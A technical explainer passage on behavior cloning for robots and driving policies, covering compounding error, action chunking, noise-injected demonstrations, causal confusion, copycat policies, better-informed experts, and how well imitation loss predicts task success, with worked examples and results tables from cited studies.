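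Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from logged data with rewards, has the same problem. The reward function in the construction is the same for every task in the family, so knowing it does not help the learner identify the system. The logs don't help either, because they contain only the expert's states, where the systems behave identically. A learner that knew the dynamics or could try out actions could avoid the problem by choosing a gain that works. The proof does not cover logs that include other people's mistakes.

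All three properties are necessary for this construction. A one-dimensional example shows why. The system multiplies the state at every step by the same factor, either 1.5 or −1.5, and the learner does not know which. Any smooth, deterministic policy that reacts only to the state fails for one of the signs. But a policy with a clock can subtract 1.5 times the state at one step and add it at the next. One of these actions brings the state to zero, though the other may triple it first. A policy with memory can infer the sign from the last step. A policy without a clock or memory can choose between the two corrections at random, with equal probability, at every step, and after ten steps the chance that the state has not reached zero is below 0.1 percent. A policy that is not smooth can choose the correction according to the size of the state.

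These tricks do not generally work when the system is unstable in open loop. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound there that grows as 2^T · ε_n, up to a constant limit, and applies to every method and every kind of policy, including those with memory. The proof needs a state with about 43 dimensions for an episode of 100 decisions. The only remedy is then to get something beyond the expert's ordinary demonstrations.

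### Executing several actions before looking again

In action chunking, a policy predicts a sequence of actions from one observation and executes several of them before observing again. Nearly all recent robot policies do this. The robot cannot react to anything while it executes the chunk, but reacting less often can help if the learner's own reactions magnify its errors.

Suppose that a system multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step, but the learner's model uses a factor of −0.9. To bring the state to zero, the learner adds 0.9 times the state, which actually multiplies it by 1.8. If the learner observes the state after every action, it repeats the mistake and the state grows by 80 percent per step. If it plans a chunk of ten actions at once, it makes the same first move and then does nothing, because its model predicts that the state is already zero. The system is stable on its own, so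 the state shrinks over the other nine steps and ends the chunk 30 percent smaller than it started. Any chunk of seven or more actions leaves the state smaller than it started.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If the system is stable in open loop and the learner's plan would be stable under its own implicit model of the system, long enough chunks keep the squared deviation from the expert's path within a constant factor of the imitation loss. The factor does not depend on the horizon, and the required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the stability constants. The learner must execute the chunk, because predicting ten actions and executing only one does not remove the feedback problem.

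They tested this on Tool Hang, a precise assembly task for a simulated robot arm, with demonstrations from a deterministic expert and a learner that saw the full state. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate, while the number of actions predicted mattered less. Chunking often suits robot arms because the policy only sends target positions, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to them and damps disturbances. Chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller.

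### Diffusion policies

A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. The usual reason for using one is that experts may solve a task in several ways. If half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy trained with squared error may aim for the middle. The lower bound suggests another possible advantage, since a diffusion policy's randomness can depend on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues found that, on the hard stable system from their proof, a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary cloning, and even less with chunks of four or eight actions. Random actions did better than any of the learned policies, because the system settles unless the actions disturb it consistently.

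Randomness does not seem to be why these policies work in practice. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow policies, which are closely related to diffusion policies, with ordinary regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. The two performed about equally on most tasks, and flow policies had a clear advantage only on a few that required high precision. On Tool Hang, the flow policy succeeded 78 percent of the time and regression 58 percent. Replacing the flow policy's random starting noise with zeros made almost no difference. Differences in demonstration style can't explain the whole advantage either, since the flow policy still led by 72 to 64 percent when a deterministic policy supplied the data.

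Pan and colleagues then built a much simpler policy that predicts an action, feeds the prediction back into the network and predicts again. During training, the second step receives a slightly noisy copy of the expert's action. The policy is deterministic when used, but it performed about as well as the flow policy. Adding only the noise or only the second step was not enough to match the flow policy. Because the policies had the same error on held-out demonstrations, Pan and colleagues attribute the benefit to more plausible actions in unfamiliar states.

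### Demonstrations with injected noise

One can also change the demonstrations to include corrections. If someone nudges the system off x = 0 in the two-system example, the expert has to react, and the recording shows whether the right gain is −1.4 or 0.9. Pomerleau obtained similar corrections by shifting camera images in software. Adding noise to the expert's actions during the demonstration produces them in the real system.

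An early version of this idea is DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories; Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017), which was designed to make the noise in demonstrations resemble the trained policy's own errors. *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) explains that DART alternates between collecting noisy demonstrations and adjusting the noise level. DART chooses the level by minimising an upper bound on distribution shift, which it can estimate from the noisy expert's episodes without running the learner.

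Laskey and colleagues report that DART performed 62 percent better on average than behavioral cloning on a real robot grasping objects in clutter. They also compared DART with DAgger, in which the learner acts and the expert provides corrections. During data collection on high-dimensional simulated tasks such as Humanoid, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5 percent, while the policies that DAgger ran earned 80 percent less than the expert.

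Zhang and colleagues show that the noise does not need to match the learner's errors. They add noise of a fixed size σ in a single round of data collection, and prove that the learner's squared deviation from the expert's path is then at most about T/σ² times the imitation loss. This bound grows linearly with the horizon T instead of exponentially, even if the system is unstable in open loop. The proof assumes that the expert stabilises the system and that the dynamics and policies are smooth. The result is consistent with the 2^T lower bound, which applies when the learner sees only the expert's undisturbed demonstrations.

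Uniform noise is enough because it moves the system furthest in the directions where errors also grow most, so the expert demonstrates the most corrections where the learner needs them. However, the recording must contain the action the expert intended, not the noisy action the robot executed. On HalfCheetah, training on the noisy actions was catastrophic with large noise, while training on the intended ones improved performance. Some demonstrations must also be free of noise, because noise moves the expert away from its usual path, and a learner that never sees that path keeps an error that more data cannot remove.

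With both precautions, one round of noisy demonstrations performed about as well as DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah. Zhang and colleagues caution that random disturbances may be undesirable in highly dexterous tasks.

### Does chunking work by reducing compounding error?

A popular explanation for why action chunking helps is that the policy makes fewer decisions, so its errors have fewer chances to compound. A robot that commits to ten actions at a time makes 30 decisions in a 300-step episode. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this explanation with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so it should not help if the benefit comes from making fewer decisions.

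Success rates in percent, for the best chunk length or delay:

| Simulated tasks | Current observation | Chunks | Delayed observation | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90, delayed policies did better than chunking. Lazzati and colleagues explain that an older observation comes from a time when the learner had drifted less, so it looks more like the training data. For smooth deterministic systems, they prove that chunks and delays of k steps have the same worst-case growth over T steps, (k + 1)^(T/k), compared with 2^T for an ordinary policy. With T = 20 and k = 10, the factors are 121 and about a million. Chunking can therefore reduce compounding error for reasons other than the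 shorter horizon.

Delays performed worse than chunking on the Robomimic tasks, most clearly on Tool Hang. Drawing a new random delay at each step closed most of the gap. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that this works like averaging several models, because each delay uses a different relationship between observations and actions.

A rival explanation is that chunking makes up for the learner's lack of memory. People often pause before they grip or insert something. A policy whose only input is the last two camera frames has no record of how long it has paused, so it may stay paused forever if it chooses a new action at every step. A policy that executes a long chunk gets past the pause.

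In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) compared the two explanations. They trained diffusion policies that saw two frames and predicted 15 actions, and varied how many of these the robot executed before looking again. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best on all four simulated tasks. With demonstrations from automated experts that needed no memory, executing a single action worked best. On a task that required screwing a leg into a table top, adding pauses and repeated alignment movements to the automated expert made longer execution useful again.

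They then used corrections to test the role of compounding error directly. If long execution helps mainly by limiting such errors, training on recoveries from the learner's own mistakes should help short execution most. Zeng and colleagues ran this test on the furniture task for two automated experts, one with memory and one without, starting from policies trained on 200 demonstrations. They tested execution lengths of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 actions, each with its own training data. In each of three rounds, they did the following:

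1. They ran the policy until it had failed 50 times.
2. A person marked the moment at which each failed episode started to go wrong.
3. They reset the simulation to that moment and let the automated expert finish the task.
4. They added 40 of these corrections to the training data and retrained the policy.

This human-gated form of DAgger shortened execution only slightly when the expert had no memory, and not noticeably when it did. The corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and problems with screwing in the leg. They did not stop the robot from idling or repeatedly realigning, because the expert that supplied them also paused and realigned.

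The result is strong evidence against compounding error as the main reason to execute long chunks on this task, but not against the mechanism in general. With only 100 demonstrations, even the policy trained on the memoryless expert did best when it executed four actions at a time. This may explain the conflict with Zhang and colleagues, whose deterministic expert supplied 100 demonstrations or fewer on Tool Hang. Libero also has only 50 demonstrations per task, and Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation there between signs of memory in the demonstrations and the benefit of chunking. The robot in the furniture task also received commands relative to its current position. An arm that starts a centimetre off and makes the planned movements stays a centimetre off, so the error doesn't fade during the chunk as it would with open-loop stability.

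If missing memory is the main problem, a policy that sees more of the past should not need long chunks. Zeng and colleagues found this on all four simulated tasks, although policies with a longer history sometimes needed more data. On the furniture task, with 1,000 demonstrations from the automated expert with memory, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time succeeded 93.2 percent of the time. The best two-frame policy executed six actions at a time and succeeded 90.6 percent of the time.

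They also tested a real robot that had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle. The best policy that saw two frames executed eight actions at a time and succeeded in 75 percent of 20 trials. A policy that saw eight frames and executed only two actions at a time succeeded in 90 percent. With so few trials, this difference could be due to chance, but adding frames also raised the success rate from 50 to 90 percent when the policy executed only two actions at a time.

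## Errors that cost different amounts, and cues that mislead

A policy with a lower imitation loss can earn a lower return even in a task with a single decision, where errors can't compound by leading to later ones. The loss is an average over decisions, and it doesn't account for how much each error lowers the return or why the expert chose the action.

### Harmless and fatal errors

Suppose a drive has 100 decisions and the car receives a reward of 1 for each decision until it crashes. At decision 41 it reaches a junction with a red light, where the expert brakes. Policy A brakes there too, but at five decisions on the straight road it steers a few centimetres to one side of the expert's line, which does not reduce its return. Policy B copies the expert perfectly on the straight road, then drives through the red light into crossing traffic.

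| | Wrong actions | Average log loss | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 5% | 0.115 | 100 |
| Policy B | 1% | 0.023 | 40 |

The log losses are calculated assuming that each policy gives the expert's action a probability of 10 percent where it errs and almost 100 percent elsewhere. Both measures of loss are lower for B. But in the performance difference identity, A's errors lose no return, while B's single error loses 60.

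A would outperform B even if each of the 100 decisions were a separate episode, so the length of the drive does not explain the difference. A would still lose nothing, and B would crash in 1 percent of episodes. The bound T²ε holds in this case, since it limits A's loss to 5 percent of the reward and B's to 1 percent. But it limits only the worst case, so the policy with the smaller bound can earn less.

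The ranking matters whenever the learner cannot match the expert everywhere, because training then trades errors in one place against errors in another. In real driving, most decisions resemble the straight road. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) warn that the most common behaviors can dominate the training objective, while rare events call for complex reactions. They tested cloned policies in CARLA, a driving simulator, and ended a drive as a failure if the car had a significant collision or ran out of time. In its training town, their best policy completed 97 percent of drives on empty roads but only 42 percent in dense traffic. Of two copies of this policy that differed only in their random training seed, one ran into other cars more often, while the other tended to stop when there was no threat and run out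 of time.

As in Ross and Bagnell's cliff example, expert labels on the learner's own states would not correct the ranking. After the crash, the expert's advice to stay put is easy to match, so B still makes only one error in 100 decisions. A loss weighted by cost-to-go, the future cost of each action, would rank A first.

### Several right answers

An expert may also have more than one good action. Suppose that half of the recorded drivers steer 20 degrees left to avoid an obstacle, and half steer 20 degrees right. A policy that always steers 20 degrees left passes safely but has an average squared error of 800, while a policy that drives straight into the obstacle has an average squared error of 400, the lowest possible. Average absolute error is the same for both policies, because it is 20 degrees for every steering angle from 20 degrees left to 20 degrees right.

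A diffusion policy, or any policy that gives a probability to each of several angles, can avoid this by learning to go left half the time and right half the time. But ordinary regression did about as well on most of Pan and colleagues' benchmarks, so few current robot tasks seem to make averaging this harmful.

A good policy can also have a high validation loss, which is the imitation loss on held-out demonstrations, when a task has several right answers. In *CLIPORT* (2021), a robot arm moves objects on a table according to a written instruction, such as to put the yellow blocks in the red bowl. If there are three yellow blocks, the arm can pick up any of them, but the validation loss is high whenever the policy picks a different block from the expert. The researchers therefore chose among saved versions of a policy by running each one on a set of validation tasks instead of comparing their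 validation losses.

If the expert picks one of the three blocks at random, even a policy that always completes the task will pick a different first block two-thirds of the time. Its log loss on that choice is 1.1 if it gives each block the same probability, and 3.1 if it gives one block 98 percent and the others 1 percent each. A network's validation loss can therefore rise as the network becomes more confident during training, while its success rate stays the same.

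More expert labels, from any state, would not lower the loss for the blocks, because the expert's choice is random. They might help with the obstacle. A car that aims for the middle soon gets close to the obstacle, usually a little to one side of its centre. The labels there are consistent if the expert always passes on the nearer side, but if it still chooses at random, their average again points at the obstacle.

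### The brake light

Giving the learner more information can make it drive worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard indicator that lights up when the driver brakes. Two networks train on the same recordings, but the dashboard is hidden from one of them. Both reach a low training loss, but the network that sees the dashboard drives badly when deployed because it has learned to brake when the light is on. Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it.

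Suppose that in every 100 decisions the expert brakes for a pedestrian for 20 decisions in a row, and that the light shows whether the driver braked at the previous decision. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on is wrong only at the first decision of the stop and the first one after it, so its error rate is 2 percent. A policy that brakes for pedestrians but misjudges one image in 20 has an error rate of 5 percent. Cloning selects the policy that follows the light. When this policy drives, the light is off at the start, so the car never brakes, the light never turns on, and the car hits every pedestrian.

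More recordings of this kind may not help. The pedestrian and the light predict different actions only at the two decisions where the expert starts and stops braking. With ten times as many drives, these decisions still make up 2 percent of the data, and the light predicts the expert's actions as well as before. Recording twice as many decisions per second makes the problem worse, because the light is then wrong only 1 percent of the time. A network that can represent the right policy may still learn it eventually, because only that policy makes no errors.

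De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simulated tasks by including the previous action in the learner's input. In three Atari games, they printed it as a symbol on the screen. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Policies trained without the previous action approached the expert's return as the number of demonstrations grew, while those trained with it needed many more demonstrations or never approached that return. In Pong, including the previous action lowered the validation loss but also lowered the reward.

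They also reprint a comparison by Wang and colleagues of two policies that learned to drive in the video game GTA V. The policy that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 for the policy that did not (lower is better). But it covered 46 percent less distance and needed an average of 2.9 interventions against 1.3. The training data already included perturbations of the expert's driving, so this form of noise did not solve the problem.

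### Finding the true causes by experiment

Recordings may not contain enough information to identify the true causes of an expert's actions. In MountainCar, a toy task in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each input gives about the expert's next action. The previous action provided 0.65 bits, and the two inputs the expert actually used provided 0.38 and 0.71. Once the previous state and action were known, each of the three added less than 0.03 bits. A standard statistical test for causes would therefore identify none of them as a cause.

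Their remedy first trains one network to work with any subset of its inputs. For each training example, the method hides random inputs and gives the network a list of those that remain. With n inputs, this produces 2^n policies in a single network. The method then runs some of these policies in the environment, one subset per episode, and records the total reward. It uses these rewards to estimate how much each input helps or hurts, and tries promising subsets more often.

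On MountainCar and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the method found the true causes and recovered most of the lost return within tens of episodes. It also worked on the Atari games after another network had compressed each image into 30 or 50 features. The method is slightly closer to reinforcement learning than plain cloning is, because it uses the return to choose which of the cloned policies to keep.

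Having the expert label the states the learner visits also addresses this problem directly. When the policy that follows the brake light drives towards a pedestrian, it reaches many states with a pedestrian ahead and the light off, and the expert labels them all "brake". But DAgger needed hundreds of expert queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. De Haan and colleagues reduced this number by asking the expert only about states where the candidate policies disagreed most. This worked on both tasks but not on the Atari games, probably because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

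Another approach needs neither an expert to query nor a reward. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the system's initial state and use the results to decide which inputs to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert, and they demonstrate it on two simple control tasks.

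It is less clear whether practice in the environment is enough by itself. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy in the environment to produce episodes that resemble the expert's. De Haan and colleagues found that seeing the previous action did not significantly affect GAIL on Hopper, although GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes. However, *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) reports that GAIL failed in a similar test.

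### Policies that repeat the last action

Two consecutive camera frames usually reveal what the driver just did, so a policy can work it out even without seeing a brake light. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call a policy that uses this information to repeat the previous action a copycat. They expect copycats when the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can infer past actions from its observations. At a traffic light, for example, repeating the previous action is right at every decision except the one where the expert drives off, so a copycat would never drive off.

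They tested for copying on six simulated robots. The clone saw only the joint positions in the current and previous frames. They then measured how well a small network could predict each policy's next action from its previous nine. On all six robots, the clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's. On Hopper, the prediction error for the clone was an eighth of that for the expert. Across the six tasks, the clones whose actions were most predictable relative to the expert's tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward.

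Their remedy is to train a second network, the adversary, to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, while training the policy to make this difficult. Removing all trace of the previous action would also remove useful information, because the next action is often the same. The adversary therefore also receives the next action as input, so the policy has to remove only the information about the previous action that the next action does not already reveal. A further penalty limits the total information in the features.

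In the Hopper results, ordinary cloning predicted the expert more accurately than two variants but earned less reward, which shows how misleading the imitation loss can be. Ordinary cloning had a mean squared error of 0.0009 on held-out demonstrations and an average reward of 293. With the adversary alone, the error was 0.0095 and the reward was 683. A version that tried to remove all information about the previous action had the highest error, 0.0146, and a reward between the other two.

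Average reward per episode, with the full method in the third column:

| Simulated robot | Cloning from two frames | With adversary and penalty | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Reacher | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |

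Labeling the learner's own states thus solved most of the problem on four of these five robots. On the sixth, Humanoid, DAgger scored only 812 against the expert's 4,963, even with 500,000 queries. Removing the history is not a good solution either. A policy that saw a single frame did worse than the two-frame clone on every robot except Humanoid, because one frame of joint positions does not show how fast the joints are moving.

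### Cars that stay stopped

A policy can also learn this habit without past frames as input. The driving policies of Codevilla and colleagues received one image and the car's current speed. In the recordings, a stopped car is almost always still stopped a moment later, so the policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. They stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem.

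Codevilla and colleagues trained driving policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations and measured the share of episodes that ended with the car stationary for at least eight seconds and no attempt to use the throttle. This share rose with the amount of data. In most conditions, the policies trained on 10 hours had the highest overall success rate. Codevilla and colleagues explain that the diversity of the recordings grew more slowly than the number of ordinary situations. All the data came from one small simulated town, so a more varied collection might not show the same decline.

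A few demonstrations that break a misleading correlation can help more than many ordinary ones. In *CLIPORT*'s real-robot experiments, the only training example with yellow blocks showed them going into a blue bowl, and the robot then had difficulty putting yellow blocks in bowls of other colors. One or two examples of blocks of the same color going into different bowls were enough to make the policy follow the instruction.

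Codevilla and colleagues reduced the inertia problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual signs of how fast the car should be going, such as free space and traffic lights. In a new town with new weather, success rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, but some cars still failed to start. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) points out that reducing inertia means using more throttle, which makes collisions more likely, and therefore adds the failure rates for inertia and collisions.

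Another remedy is to hide the misleading input during part of training. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system by Bansal and colleagues that hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples. In tests by de Haan and colleagues, this approach outperformed ordinary cloning on MountainCar and Hopper, though it improved results less than their own method did. But when Wen and colleagues applied it to whole past frames, it performed poorly on all six robots.

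Expert labels should help a car that stays stopped for a long time at a green light, because the expert would label every moment of the wait "go". But this works only if the expert doesn't hesitate in the same situations as the learner, and one of the automated experts in Zeng and colleagues' furniture task did.

### History in recent robot policies

Newer policies may have the opposite problem. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reran the predictability test on three simulated robot-arm tasks. Policies trained by regression again repeated themselves more than the expert did. For diffusion policies, the link between one action and the next was 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations, even though they were given 16 past steps.

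Their remedy is to train the policy to predict past actions along with future ones, which is nearly the reverse of using an adversary to hide past actions. This made the link between actions about as strong as in the demonstrations. On six simulated tasks, it improved performance by more than 60 percent on average over diffusion policies with the same history, and by more than 30 percent over policies with almost no history. Hiding the previous action would probably make these diffusion policies worse, so it is not a general solution.

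Additional data may also help more than the driving results suggest. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) reports that a longer history causes no catastrophic drop in performance when the network has a suitable architecture and enough data. The amount of data needed depends on the architecture and the difficulty of the movement.

### Experts who see more than the learner

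Even perfect imitation can be the wrong goal if the expert has information that the learner lacks. Suppose a driver reaches a junction where either the left or the right road is blocked, with equal probability. The expert hears on the radio which road is blocked, takes the other and earns 10 points. The learner has no radio, and taking the blocked road ends its trip with 0 points. A third, longer road is always open and earns 8 points. The learner could also stop to read a sign that shows which road is blocked, but it loses 1 point for stopping.

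| Learner's policy | Disagreement with the expert at the junction | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Go left or right at random | 50% | 5 |
| Take the long road | 100% | 8 |
| Read the sign, then take the open road | 100% | 9 |

Cloning produces the random policy, because the expert goes left and right equally often and never takes the long road or stops at the sign. Having the expert label the learner's own states would not help, because at the junction the expert would still answer "left" or "right". Imitation also gives the learner no reason to gather information that the expert already has. Song and colleagues describe this as a well-known failure of learning from better-informed experts.

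Adding rewards to the recordings doesn't solve the problem either. In the expert's logs, every left turn and every right turn earned 10, so the learner would conclude that both roads are always open. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, explain that the hidden information influences both the expert's action and the reward. In their example, a hockey player's decision to shoot and chance of scoring both depend on an injury that the coach cannot see. A learner that tries the actions itself avoids this problem, because its choices depend only on what it observes. At the junction, it would soon discover that going left earns 5 on average.

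A learner with memory can also misread its own past actions. In the recordings, a left turn is good evidence that the left road is open, because the expert knew which road was open. The learner can wrongly draw the same conclusion from its own left turn, which it made without that knowledge. Expert labels on the learner's own states do correct this error, because they show what the expert would do after the learner has turned left. This is one reason Song and colleagues expect DAgger and cloning to learn different policies from the same well-informed expert.

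Missing information matters less when the learner can recover it from its observations. In Song and colleagues' walker, dog and humanoid tasks, the last few observations revealed most of the missing information when the robots moved exactly as commanded. Under that condition, DAgger earned the highest return on all three robots and learned faster than reinforcement learning without access to that information.

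Song and colleagues then added random noise to the robots' movements, so that older observations revealed less about the current state. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger. Using more past observations did not help DAgger but sometimes improved reinforcement learning, which then needed more computation.

With such noise, the best expert to imitate may not be the one that performs best. Song and colleagues trained several experts, each with a different amount of movement noise, and used DAgger to teach learners to imitate them in an environment with a noise level of 0.2. The best learners came from experts trained with more noise than this. The improvement was substantial for a simulated humanoid and modest for a simulated dog, and it disappeared when the environment had no noise. Song and colleagues suggest that such experts act more similarly in similar states,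 so a learner that cannot tell two states apart is more likely to choose a suitable action.

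## How well imitation loss predicts success in practice

Developers would like to use the imitation loss in place of rollouts because rollouts are slow. On a real robot, each one takes minutes, and a person has to reset the scene afterwards. Success rates are also noisy. A developer needs nearly 400 rollouts per policy for an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between success rates of 50 and 60 percent. The loss on held-out demonstrations is much quicker to measure and averages over thousands of decisions.

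Several studies have measured how well imitation loss predicts task success. They usually report a correlation, either r, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, or ρ, which compares only the rankings. Since a lower loss should mean more success, a perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1 and a useless one would be near 0.

### Driving models in a simulator

For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 driving models in the CARLA simulator. The models differed in their cameras, network depth, loss function and amount of training data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving. Each model predicted only the steering angle, while the automated expert controlled the throttle and brake. The researchers tested the models at several points during training, each time on 25 drives in a town and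 weather that the training data did not include.

Among the half of the models with the lowest steering error, the correlation between mean squared error and success rate had a magnitude of only 0.39, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in success rate. Leaving out the worse half tends to weaken a correlation, but the restricted comparison is still relevant because a developer choosing a policy also compares mostly good candidates.

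Better validation data made the correlation much stronger. Adding noise to the steering during the validation drives raised it to 0.54, and using images from two extra cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right raised it to 0.77. Both changes test the network on views that the expert rarely sees but that a learner sees after a steering error. Distribution shift therefore explains part of the weak correlation.

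Changing the error measure also helped. With the original single-camera data, average absolute error had a correlation of 0.61, and counting the decisions where the error exceeded a tenth of the expert's steering angle raised this to 0.64. Weighting errors by the car's speed did not help, although errors at high speed should be more dangerous.

Codevilla and colleagues also simulated the choices a developer makes, such as how much regularization to use. In 12 such comparisons, the model with the lowest squared error was the best driver only 6 times, while the model with the fewest errors above a tenth of the expert's steering angle was the best driver 10 times. In the training town, among models trained with four regularization settings, the one with the lowest squared error completed 19 of 25 drives and the one with the highest completed 23. That difference of four drives could be chance.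 The gap between two other models with similar average errors is less likely to be chance, since one completed most of its drives and the other crashed in every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested longer and more varied drives than earlier studies and found even weaker correlations between offline metrics and driving performance. They used 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres and scored traffic violations as well as completed routes. Giving more weight to errors where the network was uncertain improved the correlation by 13 percent over earlier measures.

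### Choosing a checkpoint

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at successive stages. In most of machine learning, developers keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this rule, and the alternative of keeping the last checkpoint, on simulated robot arms that learned from human demonstrations. They ran 50 rollouts of each checkpoint they evaluated and compared the best checkpoint with the one each rule would have picked. The chosen policies had success rates 10 to 100 percent lower than that of the best checkpoint.

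Part of this difference is luck. For policies that received object positions instead of images, the researchers evaluated 40 checkpoints per run. If all 40 had a true success rate of 70 percent, the best would score about 83 percent in 50 rollouts, and a typical one would score 16 percent lower than the best. The low end of the range could therefore be noise, but a drop of 100 percent means the chosen policy never succeeded.

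### Return that swings while the loss falls

Mandlekar and colleagues also saw success rates change drastically from one checkpoint to the next. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) investigated the cause using tasks they had made as easy as possible to clone. In their main experiment, the learner had 1,000 expert episodes, each 1,000 steps long, of the simulated walker Walker2d. The expert and the simulator were deterministic, and the learner's network could represent the expert's policy. The validation loss fell smoothly during training, but the return swung sharply, even between consecutive weight updates.

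To test how sensitive the return was to small changes in the weights, researchers took a checkpoint that walked well and moved its weights step by step in two directions, each the gradient from a different random sample of the data. They ran 20 rollouts at each point. The return varied erratically, while the imitation loss changed almost linearly.

Giving the learner fresh expert episodes at every update did not reduce the swings, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Changing the size or type of network did not help either, nor did standard regularization. Sharply lowering the learning rate or computing each update from many more examples did help, but both slowed training.

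Both of these changes reduce minibatch noise. Training saves computation by estimating each gradient from a small random sample of the data, called a minibatch. Each estimate is slightly wrong, so the weights keep fluctuating around their best values. This hardly affects the average prediction error, but the policy's own feedback can magnify the effect over a long episode. Block and colleagues call this gradient variance amplification.

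In the example of the car that drifts 10 percent further from the lane centre at every decision, the expert steers back by 0.12 times the distance, a gain of 0.12. Any gain below 0.10 lets the car drift away. If minibatch noise makes the learner's gain vary around 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.03, about a quarter of the checkpoints have a gain below 0.10 and eventually leave the road. But on the expert's recordings, an error of 0.03 in the gain produces a mean squared error of only 0.000001 square metres.

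The most effective remedy was to average the weights. Training continues as usual, but a second copy of the weights, θ_avg, follows the trained weights θ slowly. After each update,

θ_avg ← (1 − γ) · θ_avg + γ · θ

where γ is a small number. This is an exponential moving average, or EMA. If each update in the example removes a tenth of the remaining error on average and γ is 0.01, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the gain from 0.03 to about 0.009. Only about 1 percent of the averaged checkpoints then have a gain below 0.10.

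Block and colleagues prove a similar result for a policy with a single weight, where the reward drops sharply when the weight is too far from its best value. With a large constant learning rate, ordinary training incurs at least half of the maximum penalty on average, while the averaged weight incurs very little. A learning rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates, would also solve the problem. The theory therefore explains why averaging reduces noise but does not show that averaging is better than lowering the learning rate.

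In their experiments, averaging greatly reduced the swings in every setting and never lowered the return. Most of the evidence comes from simulated walking robots, which can fall after a slight loss of balance. On some tasks, including Humanoid, the swings were milder even without averaging. They also report that noisy demonstrations like those used in DART reduced the swings in a small informal test.

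Language models show the same sensitivity. Block and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters on simple stories, then had checkpoints from successive updates continue the same opening, always choosing the most likely next word. Up to a certain update, the continuations have a boy and his dog fighting over a ball, but after one more update, the two share it. The validation loss barely changed between these updates. The experiment shows that the generated text is unstable, but the two stories may be equally good, so it doesn't show that quality varies as well.

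For a robot, the effect on success can be large. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a simulated arm to move a chess king between two named squares. They started from π0.5, a pretrained robot model that takes images and instructions as input, and ran 1,000 trials of each trained model. Success rates for one training run with 10,000 demonstrations and a budget of 165,000 updates were:

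| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Constant learning rate, after 90% of the updates | 29% |
| Constant learning rate, after all updates | 49% |
| Learning rate lowered to zero over the last 10% | 60% |
| Weights averaged over the last 10% | 57% |

With 1,000 trials, each rate is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. But Kripner and Straka trained each configuration only once, so another run might give different gains. They conclude that developers should compare checkpoints only after lowering the learning rate or averaging the weights.

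### Four kinds of policy on a real arm

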